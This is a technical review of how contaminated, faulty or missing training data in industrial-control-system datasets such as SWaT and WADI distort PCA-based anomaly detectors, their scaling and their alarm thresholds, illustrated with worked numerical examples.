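# How outliers, sensor faults and missing values in training data affect anomaly detectors for industrial control systems

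## How a detector learns normal plant behaviour, and what goes wrong in its data

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, actuators, controllers and supervisory software that runs a physical process such as water treatment. An anomaly detector for an ICS is a program that learns from past recordings how the process normally behaves and raises an alarm when new readings depart from that behaviour. The cause may be a cyberattack, a failing pump or a broken sensor. The recordings are seldom clean, because sensors jam, network links drop readings and some faults go unnoticed. As a result, the detector can learn abnormal behaviour as normal. Statisticians and security researchers have proposed remedies, and how well each one works depends on the kind of bad data and which part of the detector it affects.

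### One tank and its record

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), and its first stage stores raw water in a tank. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) lists the equipment in this stage, which includes a flow meter on the inlet, a level sensor (LIT-101), a motorised valve (MV-101) that lets water in, and a pump (P-101) that sends it to the second stage. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the level and controls the valve and the pump. A database server called the historian stores every sensor reading and actuator state once a second.

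The physics of the plant links the values in these columns. *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) gives the obvious example of a level that should rise when a valve opens. If the level stays flat or climbs faster than usual, someone may have falsified the reading or the sensor may have failed. An engineer could write that rule by hand, but a plant with fifty or a hundred instruments has far too many such relations to write out, so a detector learns them from the historian's records instead.

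### From historian export to alarm

The work starts with exporting the plant's data to a table with one row per time step and one column per instrument, and even this step can lose information. SWaT's historian wrote a separate file for each instrument, with fields named "questionable", "annotated" and "substituted" alongside the value and time stamp. Goh and colleagues dropped those three fields as redundant before merging the files. Historian software commonly uses such fields to mark readings that are of doubtful quality or that someone has altered. If they had their usual meaning here, dropping them removed the only built-in indication of which readings to distrust.

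The next step is preparing the data, which *Data cleaning in the process industries* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2015) divides into filling in missing data, detecting outliers, removing noise and aligning the instruments' readings in time. Security researchers usually do less. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) delete the time stamps, convert everything to numbers, drop invalid rows and remove seven SWaT pump columns that never change. They then rescale each remaining column by replacing x with (x − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the column's smallest and largest training values, so that a tank level in millimetres and a flow in cubic metres per hour both run from 0 to 1.

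The program then fits a model to the rescaled rows. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) breaks the rest of the process into separate parts. The model reconstructs or predicts each reading, and the difference from the actual reading is that sensor's error. A scoring function combines the errors of all sensors into one anomaly score per time step. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

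Designers set the threshold in several ways. PASAD, a 2018 detector that watches one sensor at a time, uses the largest score in its normal data, according to *EPASAD* (Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022). *PIA* (2026) uses a quantile of the scores. Ozbek and colleagues choose the value that works best on a validation set with labelled attacks. This gives a good operating point but requires recordings of attacks, which few plants have.

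Normal-only training fits the detector to data that supposedly contain nothing but normal operation. It is used because a running plant produces normal data every second, while known attacks on control systems are few. Kravchik and Shabtai point out that a classifier trained on labelled attacks can recognise only the attacks in its training set. A normal-only detector has no such limit in principle, since anything unusual should stand out. However, it relies on a training set that, according to Garg and colleagues, is "known or assumed" to be free of anomalies. Contamination is the presence in the training data of observations that do not represent normal operation. Researchers can log what they did on a testbed, but Goh and colleagues note that in a real industrial facility one can only assume which periods contain faults or attacks.

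### Directions, projections and residuals

Principal component analysis (PCA) is one of the simplest models to use in the middle of this pipeline, and much of the argument about contamination depends on it. If we plot the tank's level against the pressure at its floor, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1 and one dot per second, the dots form a long thin cloud along the diagonal, because deeper water presses harder. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest.

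If the cloud's centre is (0.5, 0.5), a new reading of (0.8, 0.8) is far from the centre but lies on the diagonal, because the tank is simply full. A reading of (0.8, 0.2) is just as far from the centre, and its two values are each ordinary but make no physical sense together. This mismatch can be measured with a perpendicular from the new dot to the diagonal. The perpendicular meets the diagonal at the projection, the closest point that fits the learned pattern, and the segment between the dot and the projection is the residual. The residual's length is zero for (0.8, 0.8) and about 0.42 for (0.8, 0.2).

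The same construction works with fifty sensors, in fifty dimensions. The singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to compute it. If the rows of X are the training observations and μ is their mean, the SVD factors X, with μ subtracted from each row, as USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in sensor space, and the singular values on the diagonal of S give the amount of variation along each, from largest to smallest. The first few columns of V form a smaller matrix W and span the principal subspace. The projection of a new observation x onto this subspace is μ + WWᵀ(x − μ), and the residual is x minus its projection. The number of directions to keep is a judgement call. Kravchik and Shabtai keep half as many as there are features, while Ozbek and colleagues keep enough to account for 90% of the variance.

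A detector can monitor two distances. The length of the residual, known as Q, grows when sensors stop moving together as they used to. The distance from the centre within the subspace, known as T², grows when they move together but too far. Process engineers often monitor both, and *PIA* uses the combination as a baseline. PASAD measures only the distance within the subspace. Either way, the detector depends on a mean, a set of directions and a threshold estimated from the training record.

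### The shapes that corruption takes

A cellwise outlier is a single abnormal value from one sensor at one time step, while a rowwise outlier is a time step at which most or all sensor values are abnormal.

| Corruption | How it might look in the tank's record | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Spike or error code | The level reads 600 mm, then −999, then 600 mm | Cellwise |
| Stuck value | The level repeats 612 mm for hours while water flows in | Cellwise, repeated down one column |
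| Slow bias | The level creeps a little further above the true height each day | Cellwise, across a long stretch of one column |
| Gap | One cell is blank, or a lost connection blanks all of them | Cellwise or rowwise |
| Start-up or maintenance | The tank fills from empty, or staff drain it | Rowwise |
| Unlabelled attack or fault | The pump runs on while a false level hides the falling water | Starts in a few cells, then spreads |

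Zhevnenko, Kovalenko and colleagues (2026) build several of these shapes into a stress test for detectors, using calibrated sensor dropout, linear and logarithmic drift, and added noise. They do this because, in their view, results on unmodified public datasets are a poor guide to how detectors perform in practice.

A control loop can turn a cellwise fault into a rowwise one (the last row of the table). In one SWaT attack, Goh and colleagues held the LIT-101 reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes with the pump off, aiming to overflow the tank. The effects continued through the following hour, and the data settled only after nearly two hours. A sensor that jammed at 700 mm by accident would mislead the controller in the same way. So a stuck value that the controller relies on may leave a short run of bad cells, followed by a much longer run of rows in which every value is a correct measurement of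 a disturbed plant.

Even cellwise errors that don't spread can affect a large share of rows. If each of 51 sensors gives a bad value 1% of the time, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or 40%, of all rows contain at least one bad cell. With 123 sensors the share is 71%. Throwing out every affected row would discard much of the record to remove 1% of the values. The share of bad rows may also exceed the breakdown point (the smallest fraction of bad data that can ruin an estimate) of a robust method that treats whole rows as good or bad.

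### Four datasets and their flaws

Most experiments in this field use a few public datasets. Two of the main ones come from physical testbeds, and their supposedly normal recordings have documented defects.

The most popular dataset, SWaT, was recorded in 2015 and covers 51 sensors and actuators, sampled once a second for 11 days: seven of normal operation and four with attacks. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, while SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page lists 41. The team emptied all the tanks before recording, so the plant was not yet operating normally at the start of the seven normal days. The first tank took about five hours to fill, and the tanks of the third and fourth stages took about six. The original file also included half an hour in which the storage tank drained, so the level reading LIT-101 changed with no recorded flow in or out. SUTD removed this period in a second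 version, released in 2018.

Researchers disagree about how much more to cut. Wagner, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *TimeSeAD*, a benchmark of deep-learning detectors, remove a further four and a half hours, about 3% of the 495,000 training rows. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) drops the first 2%, or just under three hours, which leaves some of the filling in the data. Garg and colleagues list 473,400 training rows, exactly six hours fewer than the full file. Two papers that report results "on SWaT" may therefore have trained on different amounts of start-up data. A plant in start-up is abnormal in many columns at once, so the training set that keeps more of it has slightly more rowwise contamination.

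A second problem with SWaT is how its attack file is labelled. Goh and colleagues labelled rows by the start and end times of each attack, so the hours of recovery afterwards count as normal. This does not affect detectors trained only on the seven attack-free days. But although Ozbek and colleagues describe a pool drawn from both the normal and the attack files, its size, 449,919 rows, is what Wagner and colleagues give for the attack file alone. It looks very much as if ten of the eleven detectors Ozbek and colleagues tested (the exception works on sequences) learned normal behaviour from the intervals between attacks. If so, even the uncontaminated baseline in that study includes data recorded while the plant was recovering.

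SWaT's training and test data also differ. Kravchik and Shabtai compared each feature's distribution in the two files, found large differences for many features, including the conductivity analyser AIT-201, and excluded those features. Operators could not do the same, because they don't have the test data in advance. This shift is a separate problem from contamination, because a training record with no contamination can still not cover what the plant does later, and no robust estimator can correct for that.

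WADI, from the same university, is a water-distribution testbed. *DAICS* (2020) lists 69 sensor columns and 54 actuator columns, recorded over 16 days. The last two days contain 15 attacks, each lasting 2 to 30 minutes. The raw table has 127 columns, and *DKD-KAN* (2026) and Wagner and colleagues both found four of them entirely empty. Other columns have scattered missing values, which Wagner and colleagues fill with the last available reading, though this has side effects. According to *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, one channel reads zero throughout the 14 normal days, and another changed calibration between the normal and attack files. After standardisation, both channels yield physically impossible values, which the paper clips at ten standard deviations.

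The larger defect is that the plant was unstable for certain periods, according to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page. A 2019 release leaves out the affected readings. Wagner and colleagues put the loss at 425,030 of 1,209,601 training rows, or 35%. At one row per second, that is 118 hours, which doesn't match the gap of about 73 hours mentioned in the dataset notes in Ecosyste.ms' *ipal_datasets*. Two later studies, *DAICS* and one by Garg and colleagues, still report the full 1.2 million rows, so about a third of their "normal" data came from periods that the dataset's makers had withdrawn.

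BATADAL, the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms, was a 2017 competition on simulated data from C-Town, a model of a real medium-sized water network. The data has hourly values for 43 signals. One file covers a year without attacks, another covers about six months with seven attacks, and a test file covers three months with seven more. According to *PIA*, the attacks last from 24 to 110 hours. Most hide their effects by replaying or shifting the recorded readings.

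The six-month file is only partially labelled, and some of its attacks are marked only approximately, according to WaterFutures' *BATADAL (BATtle of the Attack Detection ALgorithms)* page. One public loader, EPyT-Flow's *Source code for epyt_flow.data.benchmarks.batadal*, replaces the label −999 with 0, the value for "no attack", though its documentation states that the labelling is partial. Anyone who trains on the rows this loader marks 0 therefore risks training on attacks. *PIA* avoids this risk by using only the attack-free year.

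The Tennessee Eastman data come from a simulator of a chemical plant. The PASAD version in *ipal_datasets* has five scenarios, each with its training and test parts in one file. Maurya and colleagues ran the simulator themselves to produce seven attacks, some small enough to stay within sensor noise. A simulated transmitter jams only if someone programs it to, so experimenters who want corrupted training data must add the errors themselves. They then know exactly where the errors are, but they also decide what the errors look like.

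### Counting hits and misses

The experiments repeatedly use two measures, the false-negative rate (FNR) and F1. Suppose a test set has 1,000 time steps, 100 of them under attack. A detector raises 80 alarms, 60 of them on attack steps. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 60/80 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of attack steps it catches, is 60/100 = 0.60. The FNR is the share of attack steps it misses, 0.40. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), which is 0.67. If contaminated training data reduces the correct alarms to 20 while the 20 false alarms remain, the FNR doubles to 0.80 and F1 falls to 0.29.

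FNR and F1 can each mislead when reported alone. A detector that sounds the alarm at every step has an FNR of zero but, in this example, an F1 of 0.18. F1 can also make a poor detector look good. Wagner and colleagues found a single attack window of more than 35,000 steps in SWaT, which has 54,621 attack rows in total. A detector that caught only that attack and never raised a false alarm would have an F1 of about 0.78. Some papers use a "point-adjusted" F1, which counts a whole attack as detected once the detector flags any step of it. Garg and colleagues showed that a detector that raises alarms at random scores 0.96 on one dataset by this measure.

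## How a few bad values move the mean, the scale, the subspace and the threshold

A detector estimates its means, scales, principal subspace and alarm threshold from the training data, and each step depends on the ones before it. A distorted scale distorts the subspace, which changes the scores used to set the threshold. Bad readings can enter at any step, and with the standard formulas a single reading may distort the estimate if it lies far enough from the rest.

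### Influence function and breakdown point

Statisticians measure the damage outliers can do with two quantities. The influence function gives the effect of a very small dose of bad data. Take a statistic T computed on data with distribution F, and replace a tiny fraction ε of the data with copies of one value z. The influence function at z is the change in T per unit of ε, as ε shrinks to zero:

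IF(z) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εΔ) − T(F)] / ε

Here Δ is the distribution that puts all its weight on z. One bad reading among n makes up a fraction 1/n of the data, so it moves the statistic by about IF(z)/n.

For the mean μ, IF(z) is z − μ, which grows without limit. For the median, IF(z) is 1/(2f) for every z above the median, where f is the density of readings around the median. An error code of 9,999 mm therefore moves the median tank level no more than a reading of 801 mm does. For chemical plants, Wang and Romagnoli's *A Robust PCA Modeling Method for Process Monitoring* sets a stricter standard, under which the influence should fall to zero beyond some point so that absurd readings have no effect. The median's influence is bounded but doesn't fall to zero.

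*High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) defines the breakdown point of an estimate as the smallest fraction of the observations that, when replaced with arbitrary points, can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. One point among n can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n. The median's is about one half. No sensible estimate of a centre can do better, because beyond one half the bad data are the majority.

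A principal component always has length one, so outliers cannot make it arbitrarily large, and its breakdown needs a different definition. *Subspace Recovery in Winsorized PCA* (2025) defines breakdown by the angle between the estimated subspace and the clean one. Weak breakdown means that some part of the estimated subspace can end up at a right angle to the clean one, and strong breakdown means that all of it can. One row is enough to cause weak breakdown in classical PCA. But a single far-off row displaces only one direction, so a detector that keeps ten directions may still have nine good ones. Strong breakdown takes roughly as many outliers as there are directions to displace.

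| Statistic | Effect of one bad reading z in a record of n | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Moves by (z − μ)/n, without limit | 1/n |
| Median | Moves by about 1/(2fn), however large z is | About 1/2 |
| Standard deviation σ | Rises by roughly ((z − μ)² − σ²)/(2σn), without limit | 1/n |
| Range | Stretches all the way to z, however long the record is | 1/n |
| First principal component | Turns, up to a right angle | 1/n |

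These figures count whole rows. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) also counts single cells, which gives worse results. It proves that if an estimate of the centre rotates along with the data, its cellwise breakdown point is at most about 1/d, where d is the number of sensors. With 50 sensors, bad values in 2% of the cells in each column are enough to break the estimate, because they can put one bad cell in every row. The median of each sensor taken separately does not rotate with the data, so this limit does not apply to it, but PCA also needs covariances, which cannot be estimated one column at a time.

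### One error code in a tank's record

Suppose a tank's level normally stays between 500 and 800 mm, with a mean of 650 mm and a standard deviation of 80 mm. One of the 10,000 training readings is the error code 9,999.

The bad reading lies 9,349 mm above the mean but raises it by only about 9,349/10,000, or 0.9 mm. The median moves by a few hundredths of a millimetre at most. The standard deviation changes much more because it depends on squared distances from the mean. The bad reading adds about 9,349²/10,000, or 8,740, to a variance of 6,400, so the standard deviation rises from 80 to about 123 mm.

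An alarm set three standard deviations above the mean would have gone off at 890 mm, but now goes off only at about 1,020 mm. It would therefore miss a tank that fills to 950 mm because someone has tampered with its valve. That level would have been 3.75 standard deviations above the mean, and is now 2.4. Ten error codes, 0.1% of the record, push the standard deviation to about 306 mm and the alarm threshold above 1,500 mm.

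Min-max scaling does worse. The error code becomes 1, and the normal readings fall between 0 and (800 − 500)/(9,999 − 500), or about 0.03. A rise from 800 to 950 mm becomes a change of 0.016, compared with 0.5 on a scale fitted without the error code. More data doesn't help, because the range depends only on the two extreme readings.

The squeezed sensor also has less influence on PCA, which keeps the directions with the most variance. The variance of this column is now more than 400 times smaller than it would have been on clean data. If the other sensors kept their scales, the leading components will give the tank level almost no weight. Changes in the level will then appear almost entirely in the residual, where the ordinary noise of fifty other instruments can easily hide a change of 0.016.

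Some detectors compute a second scale after the model has made its predictions. Kravchik and Shabtai divide each sensor's residuals by the largest residual that sensor produced in training, then compare the largest scaled residual with a threshold. This lets one threshold serve sensors with very different prediction errors, but it also lets a single bad training reading set a sensor's scale. If a sensor's residuals normally stay below 0.05 and one bad reading produces a residual of 5, a later residual of 1 is scaled to 0.2 instead of 20. Only that sensor is affected, so the detector's overall results may look fine while the sensor is effectively unmonitored.

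They also tried scaling the residuals by their mean and standard deviation. On SWaT, this worked better when those statistics came from the test data rather than the training data, which they attributed to drift between the two files. Updating the scale with live data corrects for drift, but it also lets an attack in progress inflate the scale used to detect it.

### How one point can turn the subspace

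If one of n readings is an outlier at distance M from the mean of the others, in direction e, it moves the mean by M/n towards itself. It also adds (M²/n)(1 − 1/n) to the variance along e, which is about M²/n when n is large. It adds no variance at right angles to e. PCA ranks directions by variance, so the outlier can give a high rank to a direction along which normal data hardly vary.

Two sensors, such as the tank's level and floor pressure, might have a correlation of 0.98 after each is standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variance is then 1.98 along the diagonal where they rise together and 0.02 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. A detector that keeps one principal component therefore keeps the first diagonal.

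If one of 1,000 training readings lies 60 units out along the second diagonal, one sensor reads about 42 standard deviations high and the other 42 low. This outlier adds 60²/1,000, or 3.6, to the variance along that diagonal, raising it from 0.02 to 3.62, which exceeds the 1.98 along the first diagonal. The correlation between the sensors drops from 0.98 to about −0.29, and the first component switches to the second diagonal. Standardising the sensors again would not help, because the first component lies along the second diagonal whenever the correlation is negative.

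The detector's model of normal behaviour now follows the direction of the outlier, which is the direction it should flag. Suppose a later attack pushes one sensor three standard deviations up and the other three down. The residual has length 4.2 under the clean model, 30 times its usual size, but is zero under the corrupted one. A detector that also monitors T², the distance within the subspace, does no better, because the outlier has also inflated the variance in that direction, leaving the attack only 2.2 of the new standard deviations from the centre.

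The influence function would not have predicted this flip. *Cauchy robust principal component analysis* (Fayomi, Pantazis and colleagues, 2022) derives that function for the first component of classical PCA. With two sensors, a reading at distance γ along the component and η across it turns the component by about γη/((λ₁ − λ₂)n) radians, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the variances along the two diagonals. The effect has no upper limit, but it is zero when either distance is zero. The outlier in the example lies exactly on the second diagonal, so γ = 0 and its influence is zero. The component does not move at all while M²/n is below the gap λ₁ − λ₂ = 1.96, which here means M below about 44. Above that, it turns by a right angle.

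*The φ-PCA Framework* (Hung, Jou and colleagues, 2025) treats an outlier at right angles to the true subspace as the most severe case. Such an outlier leaves the correct directions intact but raises the variance of a noise direction, so PCA may rank the directions in the wrong order. An outlier that isn't exactly at right angles can have nearly the same effect. If the outlier in the example also lies 3 units along the first diagonal, the component turns by 84 degrees rather than 90.

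The product γη also explains the classification of PCA outliers in Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*. "Good leverage points" lie far from the centre but within the subspace, such as readings from an unusually full tank with a correspondingly high floor pressure. They can make the fitted direction more accurate, although they also inflate the variance along it. "Orthogonal outliers" lie off the subspace but near the centre once projected onto it, as in the flip above. "Bad leverage points" lie off the subspace and far from the centre once projected onto it, and they tilt the components towards themselves. A reading 30 units across the component and 3 along it turns the component by about 5 degrees. The influence function predicts only 2.6 degrees because it does not account for the outlier also narrowing the gap between the two variances.

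An error code on one sensor is more common than two sensors failing in opposite directions. The 9,999 reading in the tank example is 117 standard deviations from the mean. In a record of 1,000 rows, it lowers the correlation between the sensors to about 0.26 and pulls the first component to within 4 degrees of the faulty sensor's axis. The residual then mostly reflects the other sensor alone, so the detector barely compares the two. The attack described above now produces a residual only about 3.5 times the usual size, instead of 30 times.

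Longer records give some protection, since the distance needed for a flip grows with the square root of n. In SWaT's 495,000 training rows, a single outlier would have to be almost 1,000 units out to flip the component. Repeated outliers remove much of that protection. About 270 rows at 60 units would be enough, and a faulty sensor recording once per second would produce them in four and a half minutes.

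Milder outliers have smaller effects. Wang and Romagnoli simulated a heat-exchanger network with 16 measured flows and temperatures, took 200 samples and added moderate outliers at random positions. PCA needed eight components to explain 85% of the variance in the clean data but only seven in the corrupted data. An engineer who applied the 85% rule would have built a slightly smaller model with no sign that anything was wrong. Isom and LaBarre, in *Process Fault Detection, Isolation, and Reconstruction by Principal Component Pursuit*, list this sensitivity to outliers in the training data among the main weaknesses of PCA for process monitoring.

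### The threshold

Setting the threshold at the largest training score, as PASAD does, is the most vulnerable to bad values of the four steps. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 training scores lie below 4 and one bad reading scores 50. The threshold is then 50, and an attack that scores 30 raises no alarm.

A quantile is far less sensitive to a few bad values. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Energy Communities* (2025) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training error. Of 10,000 scores, 500 lie above that value, so a single bad score shifts the threshold by one place in the ranking. However, about 5% of normal time steps will also exceed the threshold, which is 4,320 alarms a day at one reading per second. The 99.9th percentile would reduce this to 86 a day, but ten bad scores in 10,000 would then be enough to push the threshold out of the normal range.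 The threshold can withstand only as large a share of bad scores as the share of false alarms that operators accept.

Kravchik and Shabtai get a better trade-off with a detector that raises an alarm only if the score stays above the threshold for a whole window of time steps. They choose the threshold and the window length together to keep the number of false alarms on validation data within a set limit. A one-second spike in the validation data therefore cannot raise the threshold, but a sensor that sticks for an hour can, particularly if no false alarms are permitted.

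*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) measures how contamination affects a detection threshold. Conformal methods rank a new observation's score against the scores of a reference set that should contain only normal data, much as a quantile does. With outliers making up 1%, 3% and 5% of the reference set, the false-alarm rate fell to 2.7%, 2.0% and 1.6%, while a benchmark given the outlier labels kept it at 3%. Detection also fell. At 5% contamination, the standard method detected 29% of outliers, against about 40% for the benchmark. Trimming suspicious reference points without checking them produced too many false alarms (5.4%) because some of the removed points were normal.

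### Masking and swamping

Masking occurs when outliers distort the model so much that they, or later anomalies like them, no longer look abnormal, which leads to missed attacks. Swamping occurs when the distorted model makes normal data look abnormal, which leads to false alarms.

The flipped component can cause missed attacks or false alarms, depending on whether engineers recompute the threshold. Normal readings still vary along the first diagonal, but that variation now falls in the residual, which is typically ten times larger than before. If engineers recompute the threshold from these residuals, it rises about tenfold and the detector misses attacks along the second diagonal. If they refit the subspace but keep the old threshold, set at three standard deviations of the old residual, roughly three quarters of normal readings exceed it.

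Outliers can mask themselves too. Rousseeuw and Hubert give the example of five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If someone records the fourth as 63.1, the mean goes from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value is then only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, so a common rule that flags anything beyond 2.5 would miss it. The rule would miss a larger error as well, because no value in a sample of n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.79 for n = 5.

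In a record of 10,000 readings, a single reading can be at most about 100 standard deviations from the mean, so a lone error code is easy to detect. The error code in the tank example is 76 standard deviations from the mean, even though it inflates the standard deviation. Groups of bad readings are harder to detect. If a fraction ε of the readings share the same far-off value, none of them can be more than √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations from the mean. When ε is 10%, this limit is 3, so a rule that flags readings more than three standard deviations from the mean misses all of them, even if they all read 9,999.

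The 2008 review by Hubert and colleagues describes a group like this in factory data. Philips measured nine characteristics of 677 metal parts for television sets when it started a new production line. The classical check computes each part's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the mean in units that allow for the spread and correlation of the data. With a cutoff of 4.36, this check showed only a few isolated outliers. Distances based on a robust fit showed that parts 491 to 565 deviated strongly as a group, and the company's engineers then investigated what had happened. Those 75 parts made up 11% of the data, and by the formula above, a tight group of that size can never be more than 2.8 from the mean, well short of the cutoff.

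In a second example from the review, the measuring instrument caused the outliers. Classical PCA found no large outliers in X-ray spectra of 180 pieces of archaeological glass, but a robust version picked out a group near the end of the series. Someone had cleaned the detector's window before the last 38 measurements, so it let more radiation through. Plants often clean and recalibrate their sensors, and if nobody logs the change, the historian stores the data from before and after it as one normal record.

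Swamping often occurs when the training data vary too little. If the level sensor sticks at 612 mm for 90% of the training record, the standard deviation shrinks from 80 to about 28, and a three-standard-deviation rule accepts only levels between about 533 and 699 mm. If normal levels spread fairly evenly from 500 to 800 mm, more than 40% of them would raise an alarm. In the extreme case, the WADI channel that reads zero for all 14 normal days has a standard deviation of zero, so any later movement is infinitely many standard deviations from the mean. Hubert and colleagues distinguish this failure, in which a covariance estimate "implodes" as its smallest variance shrinks to zero, from the one in which it "explodes" as its largest variance grows without limit.

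### Why bounded readings limit the damage

A breakdown point of 1/n describes the worst case, in which a bad value can be arbitrarily large. Scaled sensor data may be bounded. If each of d features lies between 0 and 1, no two rows can be more than √d apart, so a fraction ε of bad rows can add at most εd to the variance in any direction, whatever caused them.

Suppose the two sensors both run from 0 to 1, with mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.25 and a correlation of 0.98. The worst possible reading, with one sensor at 1 and the other at 0, is only 0.71 from the centre, or 2.8 standard deviations rather than 60. To flip the first component, such readings would have to make up about a quarter of the training record, or about 245 bad readings in 1,000 rows instead of one.

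The general bound becomes loose with more features. For 44 features and 1% contamination, it allows an added variance of 0.44, but only if the bad rows sit at the opposite corner of the data from the normal ones. An attack that changes three sensors can add at most 0.03 across those three columns. A valve that is open half the time has a variance of 0.25, so such an attack cannot displace the main directions of a plant's behaviour. It can reorder directions that carry less variance than it adds, including some close to the cutoff between kept and discarded components. This fits the results of Ozbek and colleagues, who min-max scaled their 44 SWaT features and found PCA among the more stable of their detectors.

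The argument weakens as the number of columns grows. *Principal Component Analysis with Contaminated Data* (2010) points out that in high dimensions, corrupted points can strongly distort PCA even when their Mahalanobis distances are very small. Suppose there are 100 columns of independent noise, each with standard deviation 1. A normal row then lies about 10 units from the centre, in its own direction. If 5% of the rows lie 10 units out in one shared direction, none of them is unusually far from the centre, but together they add almost 5 to the variance in that direction, compared with 1 in every other direction, and so determine the first component. Fifty or a hundred sensors are enough for this to matter. Detectors that work on windows of past readings, such as PASAD, add many more columns and also copy each bad reading into several windows.

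The bound also assumes that the scaling is sound. If the minimum and maximum come from a record that contains the 9,999 code, every value still lies between 0 and 1, but the normal levels occupy only 3% of that range. The error code is still 117 of their standard deviations away, because rescaling a column does not change distances measured in standard deviations. Engineers can avoid this by scaling with the instrument's physical span and clipping anything outside it. If the level sensor's span is 0 to 1,000 mm, the error code becomes 1,000 mm, which is 4.4 standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation of the 10,000 readings then rises from 80 to 80.1 instead of 123.

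## What missing values and their replacements do to the model

A missing value leaves an empty cell in the training record, unlike an error code, which puts a wrong number there. The usual formulas for the mean, the covariance and the SVD need a number in every cell, so whoever prepares the data must delete the affected rows or columns, or else fill in a value. The model then gives the filled-in value the same weight as a measurement.

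### Why readings go missing

Lost connections are a common cause of missing values. *Don't Just Impute, Detect* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2026) notes that industrial networks tend to lose data in blocks, with several sensors dropping out for many time steps in a row. Maintenance staff also disconnect instruments to clean or calibrate them, and some sensors report less often than others. Many historians store by exception, saving a new reading only when it differs from the last saved one by more than a set amount. When an engineer exports such data at one row per second, the tank level is blank for every second in which it did not change.

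The damage from missing values depends on whether the loss is related to the state of the plant. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2025) defines the three standard cases, where X is the complete data and M is a table of ones and zeros that marks which cells are observed. Data are missing completely at random if P(M | X) = P(M), as when a radio link drops packets regardless of what they contain. They are missing at random if P(M | X) = P(M | X_obs), meaning that the loss depends only on X_obs, the values the historian recorded. This is the case when a level transmitter cuts out whenever a certain pump runs, if the pump's state is on record. Data are missing not at random if the loss depends on the missing values themselves.

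Completely random gaps shorten the record without biasing it, but gaps that are not random can bias it badly. Suppose a tank's level is spread evenly between 500 and 800 mm, but the transmitter fails whenever the water rises above 700 mm. The remaining readings have a mean of 600 mm and a standard deviation of 58 mm, so a three-standard-deviation rule raises an alarm at 773 mm. Once the transmitter works again, about 9% of normal readings will trigger the alarm. Fan classifies the usual gaps in chemical plants, such as those from sensor breakdowns and process shutdowns, as typically not random, which is the hardest case to correct.

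### Deleting rows

The simplest fix is to delete every row that has a missing value. If 1% of the cells were missing at random, this would remove 40% of SWaT's rows. It would remove every row of WADI, which has four empty columns. Deletion also joins rows recorded minutes or hours apart, so a detector that predicts each reading from the previous ones learns from jumps that never happened.

Detectors that work on windows of past readings lose even more data. If 1% of a sensor's readings are missing at random, about 63% of its 100-reading windows contain a gap.

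### Filling with zeros or the mean

Zero filling treats a missing reading as a measurement of zero. In the tank example, where the mean is 650 mm and the standard deviation is 80 mm, replacing 10% of the readings with zeros lowers the mean to 585 mm. The variance becomes 0.9 × (80² + 650²) − 585², or about 43,800, so the standard deviation rises to about 209 mm. Three standard deviations below the mean is now a negative level, so an attacker could drain the tank completely without triggering the rule. If the floor pressure sensor has no gaps, the correlation between its readings and the level falls from 0.98 to about 0.34.

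If a lost connection blanks all the sensors at once and zeros replace the missing values, the first principal component may do little more than separate the rows with a connection from those without one. Suppose there are fifty sensors, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5, and zeros fill 10% of the rows. These rows add 0.1 × 0.9 × 50 × 0.5², or about 1.1, to the variance along a single direction, more than four times the variance of a valve that is open half the time.

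If a program standardises the columns before it fills the gaps, filling them with zero is the same as filling them with the mean, because each standardised column has a mean of zero.

Mean filling avoids these extremes but weakens the correlations between sensors. Suppose 36% of the level readings are missing completely at random and the program replaces them with the mean. The filled values add nothing to the level's variance or to its covariance with any other sensor, so both shrink to 64% of their true values, and the standard deviation shrinks to √0.64, or 80%. Correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so the level's correlation with the pressure is multiplied by 0.64/0.8 = 0.8 and drops from 0.98 to 0.78. If the pressure sensor also loses 36% of its readings, independently of the level sensor, and they are filled the same way, the factor is 0.64.

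This matters for PCA because the detector's sensitivity depends on how tightly the sensors are correlated. Mean filling raises the variance off the main diagonal from 0.02 to about 0.22, so the attack that pushes the two sensors in opposite directions leaves a residual about 10 times the usual size instead of 30.

### Carrying values forward and interpolating

Carrying the last value forward is common in benchmarks. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) does this for five datasets, including SWaT and WADI, and fills any gaps left at the start with the next available reading. This is correct if the historian stores by exception, because a blank then means the value barely changed. If the connection was down, carrying the value forward produces the same pattern as a stuck sensor. If a tank's level rises 0.5 mm per second, it rises 5 mm during a ten-second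 gap, which hardly matters. During a ten-minute gap it rises 300 mm, and the filled record shows a flat line followed by a jump of 300 mm in one second.

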